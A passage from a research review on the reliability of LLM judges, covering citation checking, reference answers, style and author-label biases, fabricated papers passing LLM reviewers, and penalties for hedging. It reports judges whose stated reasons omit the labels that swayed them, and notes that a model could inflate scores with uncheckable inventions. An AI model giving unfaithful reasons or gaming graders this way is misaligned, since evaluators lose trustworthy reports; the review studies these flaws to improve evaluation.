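If DeepSeek-V3.2 checked 1,000 references, 50 of them (5%) faulty, at its rates in *HALLMARK* it would catch about 46 of the faulty ones and reject about 667 of the 950 real ones. Only 46 of its 713 rejections would be correct, a precision of about 6%. Its precision on the test set was about 60%, because a much larger share of those references was faulty.

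The results are even worse in the extreme case from *CiteAudit*, Sonnet 4.5 on the first set. At those rates, a judge would reject about 941 of the 1,000 references, and 5.3% of those would be faulty, compared with 5% of references picked at random.

The table applies the formula to nine of the twelve models that Kim and colleagues tested, with 5% and 30% of references faulty.

| Judge, without search | Faulty references caught | Real references rejected | Precision at 5% | Precision at 30% |
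|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 24% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 23% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 21% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 15% | 59% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% | 13% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 10% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 53.3% | 8% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 6% | 36% |

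The ratio of d to f determines the order of the models, whatever the share of faulty references. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first because it rejects so few real references, even though it catches far fewer faulty ones than Opus. Precision doesn't count the faulty references that a judge misses. If 30% of references were faulty, about 19% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted would be faulty, compared with about 5% for Opus.

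The 5% column is closer to published papers, though 5% is still too high, since audits of those papers put the share of fabrications below 2%. The 30% column is closer to answers that a model wrote from memory, where a rejection by one of the better judges is usually right. All these figures assume that the rates from a test on machine-learning papers carry over to other subjects, and they are probably optimistic for less widely discussed literature.

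### From references to facts

A judge depends on knowledge in the same way when it decides whether an answer is correct. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this in *No Free Labels* with 200 questions: 160 on business and finance, written by professionals, and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered each question, producing 1,200 responses. Experts gave three verdicts on each response, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear consensus.

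Five of the six models then judged the responses. Each had also answered the questions, so the researchers could compare how it judged when it had answered correctly and when it had not. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the pairwise test, every pair had one correct and one incorrect response.

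| Judge | No reference answer, judge had answered correctly | No reference answer, judge had answered wrongly | Expert's reference answer, judge had answered correctly | Expert's reference answer, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
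| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions it had itself answered incorrectly. Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. The pattern was the same in pointwise judging, where GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.16.

The questions a model gets wrong may also be harder to grade, which could explain some of the drop. But when the researchers added an expert's answer to the prompt, agreement on the same responses recovered strongly, so missing knowledge must account for much of the problem. Judges were also more likely to pass a wrong response if they had written it themselves, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

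A judge that can't answer a question correctly doesn't judge better by writing its own reference answer. When GPT-4o did this for questions it had got wrong, its kappa in the pairwise test fell from 0.30 to 0.16. It was comparing the responses with an answer that was probably wrong.

Whether a reference answer is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference answer, 0.61 with one that GPT-4o wrote and people verified, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with one that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Reference answers also contain unintended errors. The mathematics and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's 40 reference answers to those questions, and 15 of them had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

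The judges in *No Free Labels* are old, and newer models could answer more of these questions. They should therefore be able to grade more answers, though there would still be some they couldn't grade. Evaluators also tend to write harder questions as models improve, so judges may keep getting questions near the limit of their knowledge.

### Which way judges err without a reference answer

Agreement scores do not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Across three languages, judges without a reference answer tended to be too lenient, accepting incorrect answers. Adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in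 some settings, and the changes generally brought the judges closer to a sample of human verdicts.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar tendency in pointwise scores for general questions. Twelve judge models, three of them trained for judging, gave scores that clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone.

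Relevant knowledge can help a judge even when it isn't given the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs and measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect items, where guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge in the prompt, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Some of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because correct answers in this test repeat it.

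A reference answer is less useful when many different answers would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested a judge on 310 summaries and found signs that it marked more correct sentences as wrong when it had a reference summary, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A good summary can include a true detail that the reference leaves out, and a judge may mistake that detail for an error.

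### When knowledge runs out

Many models rejected unfamiliar references when the prompt asked them to look for fabrications, but judges grading whole answers tended to accept what they could not check. The difference in task probably explains much of this, since a change in wording alone had a large effect on false rejections in *HALLMARK*.

The experiments showed that judges become less reliable on questions they cannot answer, and that supplying the missing knowledge restores much of that reliability. They did not directly measure whether appearance has more influence on the verdict in those cases, but this is a reasonable inference, because a judge that cannot check an answer's content still sees its length, tone and references. The altered titles that models missed in *HALLMARK* fit this account, since they look just like real ones, but they don't prove it, because spotting them also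 takes unusually exact knowledge.

A judge may also habitually give the same verdict, whatever a reference looks like. Small Qwen3 models flagged more than 95% of the references that Kim and colleagues showed them, so appearance could have had little effect on their verdicts. To tell whether a judge is responding to appearance or following a habit, researchers would need to give it claims it cannot check and vary only how those claims look.

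## Does academic-sounding prose raise the score?

Several experiments come close to that design. They keep an answer's content the same and change its wording, its formatting or a label describing its author.

Academic-sounding prose usually combines jargon, formal structure, a confident tone, some hedging, length and claims of expertise, so it is hard to tell which of these a judge responded to. For example, the wrong answers in Yin and colleagues' test contained both scholarly jargon and invented citations.

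Researchers have tested jargon, formatting, length, confident tone and labels such as "expert" separately. Jargon does not clearly raise scores by itself, though some judges don't mark it down as people do. Formatting and author labels have produced larger effects. Formal wording is harder to isolate because a formal rewrite easily adds jargon and length. Of these experiments, only *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of LLM peer review, tries to vary formal wording alone. It rewrites a paper's language while preserving its claims, terminology, citations and length.

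Win rates alone cannot show which quality of an answer influenced the judge, because good answers probably score higher on many qualities at once. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), an analysis of judges' preferences, the more assertive of two answers won 64.9% of the time and the more technical one 63.7%, but the one that qualified its claims more also won 64.6% of the time, and the more readable one 62.0%.

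### Jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated the effect of jargon by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite added technical terms, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in advice about blood pressure. The second put that version back into plain language. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. They made 100 such pairs from questions users had asked on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models.

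Three crowd workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Excluding ties and split votes, the workers chose the version with jargon in 20.9% of pairs. Four reward models, whose scores are used to train other models, chose it in 47.5%.

The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they did not favor it. The gap arose because people disliked jargon and the models had almost no preference. The models also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Given how often the models and people each chose jargon, unrelated choices would have produced disagreement on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices gave almost no indication of which version people preferred.

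The 20.9% is not a universal standard, however. The crowd workers were members of the public, and specialists might have preferred the technical version.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three general models, as LLM judges. Their choices differed from people's most on length and vagueness, not on jargon. To test vagueness, the researchers paired a specific answer to a question about language-technology research with one that touched briefly on many aspects of the subject. The reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, and their choices again differed from people's more than half the time. Three of the researchers served as the human judges in this test because the questions required expertise.

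A preference for vague answers is a particular problem for factual grading. A broad statement is harder to refute than a specific one, so a judge looking for errors finds fewer in it. The researchers suggest that vague answers may have escaped penalties in the reward models' training data for the same reason.

The training data may also explain the indifference to jargon. All four reward models learned from the same collection of human preferences. In a sample of 2,500 examples, people preferred the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had any. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which they had added jargon, vagueness or length to the losing answer. After this training, the models chose the answer with jargon in just over 23% of pairs, close to the human rate, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

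### Formatting, length and confidence

A journal article consists mostly of plain paragraphs, so a preference for formatting is different from a preference for academic tone. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted in markdown (with features such as headings and bullet points) and one in plain prose. It also tested length, using 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or padded answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one, so a judge with no preference scores 0.

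| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people also compared 30 of the markdown pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

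With only two annotators, the human figure is uncertain, and other evidence conflicts with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models chose answers formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs, and the crowd workers chose them about as often. Some of the apparent formatting bias may therefore match what many readers want. Soumik did not compare formal with casual wording, so his results provide little evidence about academic tone. If anything, four of these judges might prefer a bulleted answer to one in dense academic paragraphs.

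The effect of length depends on the judge. Three judges favored padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. When the shorter answer was a complete answer cut short, all five judges chose the complete one in at least 88% of pairs, so they could recognize when extra length was useful.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a confident tone affects judges' verdicts. They showed judges a document with two summaries and rewrote one to sound more assertive without changing its facts. The five judges were small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The more assertive tone moved about 4% to 11% of all verdicts toward that summary. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller shifts may be noise.

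Yin and colleagues' companion test showed that a confident tone usually doesn't mislead larger judges on questions they can answer correctly. Penalties for hedging are a separate problem because they can lower the scores of correct answers that express justified doubt.

### Labels for experts, education and dates

An answer can also gain authority from a description of its author. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this without changing the answers. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, which collects everyday explanations written by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. After each pair they added two invented labels, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and a matching sentence that dated the other response to 1950. The judge chose the better text and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped the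 labels and asked again.

They report two measures. For labels a and b:

Verdict shift rate = P(first text wins | first is a, second is b) − P(first text wins | first is b, second is a)

Cue acknowledgment rate = share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), the same group's earlier study of two judges, gives the raw numbers for one case. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose that answer in only 42. The verdict shift rate is therefore 30 percentage points in favor of the new label.

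On ELI5, the date labels shifted verdicts toward "new" by 30 points for GPT-4o, 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32 for Qwen3 235B, and 37 for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B. Claims of expertise also shifted verdicts. GPT-4o favored an answer labeled as a human expert's over one from an unknown source by 18 points, compared with 7 when the author was labeled only as human. Llama 3 favored "educated" authors over "uneducated" ones by 36 points.

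The table gives the results for the stories. Shifts are in percentage points toward the first label named.

| Judge | New over old | Reasons mentioning date | Educated over uneducated | Reasons mentioning education | Human over LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% | 45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% | 25 |
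| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 11 |

With 100 pairs per test, some of the smaller shifts could be chance. Labels for the author's gender give a rough idea of the noise, since they produced shifts between −6 and +4 points with no consistent direction. On ELI5, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama 3 favored human over LLM answers by only 6 or 7 points, which is not much beyond that noise, although all four shifts were in the same direction. The larger shifts for dates and education are too big for chance to explain.

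A net shift can also hide changes that cancel out. If new labels make 35 verdicts favorable and 5 unfavorable, the net shift is 30 points even though 40 verdicts changed. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed only the name of the file that a judge was assessing. It found a small average effect and a further effect, at least as large, that varied from document to document. A small average shift is therefore weak evidence that a label had no influence on individual verdicts.

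A judge could plausibly be right to use such labels on ELI5, since an expert is more likely to be correct than an unknown author, and an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. The case for using them is much weaker for the stories, where the author's education shifted Qwen3's verdicts by 74 points. A story is no better or worse for having an educated author, and the judge had the full text.

The labels in this study came from the evaluation prompt, which a judge has some reason to trust. The study did not test whether judges respond the same way when an answer describes its own author as an expert.

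### What a judge's reasons leave out

The judges' written reasons rarely revealed the effect of the labels. Claude 3 Haiku showed a 71-point preference for stories labeled as new, but its reasons never mentioned the date. On ELI5, the date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's reasons and 57% of Qwen3's, but in none of the other four judges' reasons. In *The Silent Judge*, no reason from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label. Both models cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

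When a judge mentions a label, that doesn't show the label affected its verdict. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of the reasons they gave on ELI5, but the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by 0 and −3 points, respectively.

One explanation is the output format. The prompt asked for the chosen answer first and the reason second. A language model generates text in order, so the reason could not have influenced the choice.

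A judge's stated reason can also be accurate and still leave out what decided the verdict. A judge may choose an answer and correctly praise it as clear, but when the two answers swap labels, the same judge may reject that answer and praise the other as thorough. Either verdict looks fine on its own, so to detect the bias, an evaluator has to change the labels, keep everything else the same and ask for a second verdict.

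### Fabricated papers and a legal exam

Whole documents can have a professional style and much more serious faults. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers about experiments that never took place. Three LLM reviewers (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper from its text alone. The researchers required an average score of 7 for acceptance, so that the reviewers would accept real submissions at about the same rate as the ICLR 2025 conference (31.7%).

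At that threshold, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the type of fabrication. At a slightly lower threshold of 6.67, they accepted between 49% and 82%. The fabricated papers therefore did about as well as real submissions or better.

Polished writing probably explains only part of this. Papers whose main feature was polish were accepted 44% of the time at the higher threshold, well below the 67% for the most successful type. The study also didn't test the same claims in plainer prose, so its results can't show how much style contributed.

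The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem but still scored the paper high enough for acceptance. Depending on the type of fabrication, o3 flagged integrity concerns in 26% to 51% of papers, and it still gave 26% to 52% of those papers a score high enough for acceptance. The other two reviewers flagged concerns in fewer than 9% of papers.

Jiang and colleagues then had the reviewers check explicitly for fabrication, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. At least one reviewer raised a concern about 86% of papers, up from 57%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. In classifying papers as real or fabricated, o3 was right 67% of the time, GPT-4.1 50% and o4-mini 46%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

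A Polish legal exam allows a direct comparison between an LLM judge and expert graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a set case. The official jury and GPT-4o both graded the drafts. GPT-4o's prompt included the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

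| Author of the draft | Jury, total | GPT-4o, total | Jury, use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of law (of 30) | Jury, language (of 10) | GPT-4o, language (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 11B | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The models had misapplied real provisions and cited others that do not exist. The jury gave all three drafts zero for their use of law, while GPT-4o gave each 28 out of 30. The jury was impressed at first because the drafts looked formally correct and well written, but found the errors when they read more closely.

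General leniency, or an inability to apply the legal analysis in the prompt, would explain GPT-4o's three scores better than polished prose would. The jury found the draft by Bielik, a small Polish model, so terse that it was incomprehensible, but GPT-4o still gave it 85 points. With three drafts, one case and one LLM judge, the exam is too small to show whether polish raised the scores. It does show that a reference answer, which helped judges so much with short factual questions, doesn't guarantee sound grading when the judge has to check a long legal argument.

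### When a careful style is evidence

A judge that cannot check the facts might reasonably give style some weight, because a writer who uses technical terms correctly and organizes an argument well may also have checked the facts.

How strongly academic style indicates accuracy depends on who wrote the text. A person usually needs some knowledge of a field to write like a specialist in it, but a language model can imitate specialist prose on almost any subject, whether or not its facts are right. GPT-4.1's exam draft was almost indistinguishable from a professional's work but earned no marks for its use of law. LLM judges mostly grade text by other models, so style is weak evidence of accuracy for most of what they grade.

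Relying on style can also be unfair to human writers. Jiang and colleagues warn that systems trained mainly on mainstream academic prose may treat unusual style as a sign of misconduct and so penalize non-native English speakers and neurodivergent researchers.

### Asking for evidence before a preference

If a judge forms a preference first and justifies it afterwards, a natural remedy is to reverse the order. Tapwal and colleagues propose a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

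1. The judge writes notes on each answer's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support each note. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The judge adds up the scores to reach a verdict and justifies it from the notes.

With this protocol, the assertive rewrite moved at most 2% of verdicts toward the more confident summary, compared with 4% to 11% under the ordinary prompt. Fixing the notes seems to be essential, because the shift grew to between 8% and 14% when the judges considered the same four criteria without fixed notes. The researchers suggest that a criterion such as fluency lets the judge reward an assertive tone.

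Part of the improvement may come from more frequent ties. Most of the tests compared two paraphrases of the same summary, for which a tie is the right verdict. The judges almost never declared a tie under the ordinary prompt, but declared ties for 82% to 94% of pairs under the new protocol. A judge that nearly always declares a tie is hard to sway, but it may also fail to choose the better of two unequal answers.

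A larger test of a similar idea found that it made judging worse. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) collected 24,000 judgments from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on three datasets. The judge wrote down the evidence in one call, then had to base its verdict only on that fixed record. The judges agreed less often with the datasets' preferences, and their verdicts depended more on which answer came first. Asking for evidence and a verdict in a single call gave results close to ordinary judging. The harm therefore seems to come from making the record the only basis for the verdict, perhaps because notes leave out details that matter to the comparison.

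Both results may hold, because the first study tested whether irrelevant cues could sway small models, while the second tested whether stronger models reached the preferred verdict. An evaluator who adopts the protocol should test for both.

Judges can also ignore evidence they have written down themselves. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When the evidence conflicted, they could say so, but they often ruled one way. In 27 of 58 such rulings by one open-weight judge and 13 of 37 by another, the judge's own list included evidence against its verdict. The proportion was higher for the other judges.

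Another approach is to warn the judge about style, as Yin and colleagues did with some success. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) adapts the warning to each text. A separate model identifies the style used to present a research idea and estimates how far it departs from neutral prose. It then instructs the judge to correct for that style.

All of these methods work best when the judge has a source to check against. In the summary test, the judge could quote the original document. A judge grading a factual answer without its sources can quote only the answer, so it may repeat a fabricated claim in its notes with the same confident wording. For fabricated papers, Jiang and colleagues recommend tying the score to integrity concerns, so that a flagged paper could not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrode the flag.

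## When do judges mark down correct answers for lacking sources?

Rules that require evidence can also lead a judge to reject correct answers. The rubric may require a source that the user never asked for, the instructions may limit the judge to documents that don't cover the claim, or the scoring rule may count "not found" as "unsupported". Even without such rules, a judge may treat a bad citation or an admission of uncertainty as a sign that the claim is wrong.

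Evaluators can change the rubrics, instructions and scoring rules because they write them. They have less control over how a judge reacts to bad citations and expressions of doubt, because those reactions come from the model itself.

### Rubrics and evidence rules

*FindLink* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt for a judge that grades answers about gastrointestinal cancer research. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, weighing five criteria equally. Three are the answer's quality, whether its claims follow from the evidence, and whether it overstates them. The other two are whether citations support the claims they are attached to and whether any important claim lacks a citation. The judge is instructed to ignore both citation criteria when a question does not require citations.

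That exception can change an answer's score substantially. Human reviewers scored some of the same answers by averaging their marks on the criteria that applied. Suppose an answer without citations earns 5 on each of the other three criteria and 0 on the two for citations. Its average is (5 + 5 + 5 + 0 + 0)/5 = 3 if the question requires citations and 5 if it doesn't. The lower score is fair when the user asked for sources, but a rubric that always includes the citation criteria would lower the score by two points even when the user didn't.

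The same prompt tells the judge to use only the documents supplied with the question and ignore anything it remembers. This prevents errors from faulty memory, but it also means the judge can't tell a true claim that the documents don't cover from an invented one. An answer whose central claim lacks support normally gets at most 2 points, even if the question didn't require citations. An answer can still score well if it declines to draw a conclusion because the evidence is too thin.

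A judge can agree with people overall and still be much harsher on one system. On 24 questions, the judge's average scores for 12 systems had a correlation of 0.96 with those of three human reviewers, but it gave Hunyuan-7B an average of 2.25, while the reviewers gave it 3.48. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

A scoring rule can also reject a citation before any judge sees it. In *InsightRAG*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 84 claim-citation pairs from literature surveys written by six systems. A judge read the full text of the cited paper and decided whether it supported the claim. Ten pairs had no retrievable source, so the researchers labeled those citations "unsupported" without calling a model.

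The judge found support in 51 of the other 74 pairs and none in 23. Ten of the 33 "unsupported" labels (30%) therefore came from the rule and not from reading a paper. The share of supported pairs is 61% with those ten and 69% without them. The rule makes sense for measuring whether a reader could check the survey, and some of the ten references may be invented. But the label doesn't show whether a claim is true, and a claim citing a real paper that the researchers couldn't obtain would get the same label.

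In another test, the judge saw only the citation's entry in the reference list, usually a title, a web address and similar details. Its instructions were not to assume any support that the entry didn't clearly imply. Few titles state a paper's findings in detail, so a judge following this rule could reject many sound citations. For one system, a plain language model, 44% of claims passed this test across ten topics, compared with 11 of 14 (79%) when the judge read full papers on two topics. But another system's pass rate was lower with full papers, at 14% compared with 28%, so the small samples and different topics may explain both differences.

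Lin and colleagues were more careful in their prompt for scoring a survey's overall quality. They forbade the judge to infer that a citation is fabricated just because the work is unfamiliar or its title, year or style looks odd. This guards against the mistake of rejecting real papers they did not recognize, which many models made in *HALLMARK*.

### Scoring claims that the judge can't settle

Suppose an answer makes ten claims. A judge with access to documents finds support for seven, evidence against none, and no evidence either way for three. The score depends on how the evaluator treats those three:

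- If missing evidence counts as false, the score is 7/10, or 70%.
- If the evaluator excludes claims without evidence, the score is 7/7, or 100%.
- If the evaluator reports them separately, the result is 70% supported, 0% refuted and 30% not found.

Two other answers show what each rule hides.

| Claims supported, refuted, not found | Missing counts as false | Missing excluded | Reported separately |
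|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 0, 3 | 70% | 100% | 70% / 0% / 30% |
| 7, 3, 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% / 30% / 0% |
| 1, 0, 9 | 10% | 100% | 10% / 0% / 90% |

If a judge counts claims as false when it finds no evidence for them, an answer with three unverified claims gets the same score as one with three proven errors. This also penalizes answers on subjects with few accessible documents, or about events too recent for the judge's sources. If the judge excludes unverified claims instead, an answer with one supported claim and nine untraceable inventions scores 100%, so a model can raise its score by making claims that nobody can check.

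Separate reporting avoids both problems and gives a range for the answer's true accuracy. If s is the number of supported claims, u the number not found and n the total, and the judge's labels are right, then:

s/n ≤ accuracy ≤ (s + u)/n

For the first answer in the table, the range is 70% to 100%, depending on how unsettled claims are treated. The same choice caused the gap between 68% and 98% in *LLMpedia*.

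An evaluator who needs a single number can have people investigate a sample of the unsettled claims. If a share q of the sample is true, the estimated accuracy is (s + qu)/n. With two thirds true, the first answer would score (7 + 2)/10, or 90%. The evaluator should estimate q separately for each model, because when a model invents more, a smaller share of its claims that were not found will be true.

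Labels can help separate "not found" from "false". Wei and colleagues instruct their own question-answering system to use "refuted" only for claims with explicit evidence against them. They define "not established" to mean that a claim has not been established, not that it is false.

### True claims with bad citations

An answer can also lose credit because it has a citation. Khurana and colleagues studied this with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, giving four combinations of about 55,000 prompts each. The models also assessed every claim with no citation attached.

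Three models answered the full set of prompts, and four answered a balanced sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each claim and marked each response as hallucinated or not. The table shows how a fabricated citation changed the error rate, compared with the same type of claim without a citation.

| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Increase, in percentage points | Errors on false claims |
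|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | more |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | more |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | more |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | no clear change |

Khurana and colleagues interpret errors on true claims as denials. On that reading, a fabricated citation made every model 3 to 22 points more likely to deny a true claim. They also describe true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model, but in their tables, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims without any citation (42.2% and 19.4%).

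Fabricated citations reduced the errors that Llama, GPT and Claude made on false claims, by between 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama, but increased the errors of both Gemma models and Phi-4 by up to 4.6 points. The researchers suggest that a citation makes some model families examine a claim more closely and others more likely to accept it.

Scrutiny explains the first group's results well, because a model that becomes readier to reject any claim will make more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones. Trust explains the second group's results less well, because it should have reduced errors on true claims, and these models made more. The citation seems to have just made their verdicts less accurate. The journal's prestige had no consistent effect in any of the seven models, which is further evidence against simple deference to authority.

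The increase on true claims varied by subject:

- **General knowledge** had the highest error rates. With a fabricated citation, Llama made errors on 78% of true claims, Claude on 77% and GPT 5.4 mini on 69%.
- **Law** had the smallest increases, many of them not statistically significant.
- **Medicine** had increases that depended on how much room a model's original error rate left for a rise.
- **Science** appeared to show fewer errors in some models that had started with high error rates. The researchers consider this an artifact of those starting rates.

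A mismatch between claim and citation may explain part of the effect. All seven models did worse on legal claims when the citation came from a field other than law, and the difference was significant for five. DeepSeek's error rate on these claims was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. For that model, fabrication accounts for only about 4 of the 19.6 points in the table. But many of the real citations were a poor match for their claims. Half came from a different field, and the researchers attached the details of papers on other subjects to general-knowledge claims. A model could reasonably object to such a citation, though not to the claim.

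The single label also leaves some doubt about what the models got wrong. Qwen3-8B received information about the source as well as the claim's label, so it may have marked some responses as hallucinated for repeating a fake source, even though they confirmed the claim.

AuthorityBench tests models that assess claims, not judges that score answers. A judge also sees a question, a rubric and sometimes a competing answer, any of which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The results still suggest the precaution of removing the citation before asking whether the claim is true, then checking the citation separately. However, models such as Llama and Claude would then lose the extra caution that citations gave them on false claims.

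### Honest doubt

An answer should express uncertainty when the model is unsure, but a judge may mark it down for hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with five judges. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure" to existing answers without changing the facts, and people corrected any unnatural wording.

In the pointwise test, the judge received a reference answer and had to mark each answer correct or incorrect. In the pairwise test, it had to pick the correct one of two answers. The pointwise columns below cover correct answers written by GPT-4.

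| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Correct answers accepted, hedged | Pairs judged right, both plain | Pairs judged right, only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

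In the pointwise test, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers fell by 19 points when they were hedged. It could compare each answer with the reference, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the false rejections. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. In the pairwise test, every judge did worse when only the correct answer was hedged, and Llama 3 8B chose the confident wrong answer more than half the time.

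Human graders showed almost no such effect. On 100 of the answers, their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain versions and 87.0% for the hedged ones. Different people graded each version, and the sample is small, but a penalty as large as GPT-4o's would probably have been visible.

The penalty can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither hedged, but 22.8% when the researchers added hedges to its answers.

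Those judges are old models, and newer ones may do better. Hesitant wording rarely misled the three judges in Yin and colleagues' companion test. But they could usually identify the true answer, so the test doesn't show how they treat hedging when they can't identify it.

Recent reward models still penalize hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of an answer. The models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. When both answers were wrong in the same way, all five models preferred the one without the hedge.

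The researchers reduced the bias by finding the direction in each model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers, then removing it. Average accuracy on a general test, RewardBench 2, stayed at 70.1%. The adjusted models still preferred direct answers on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and preferred hedged answers on the rest.

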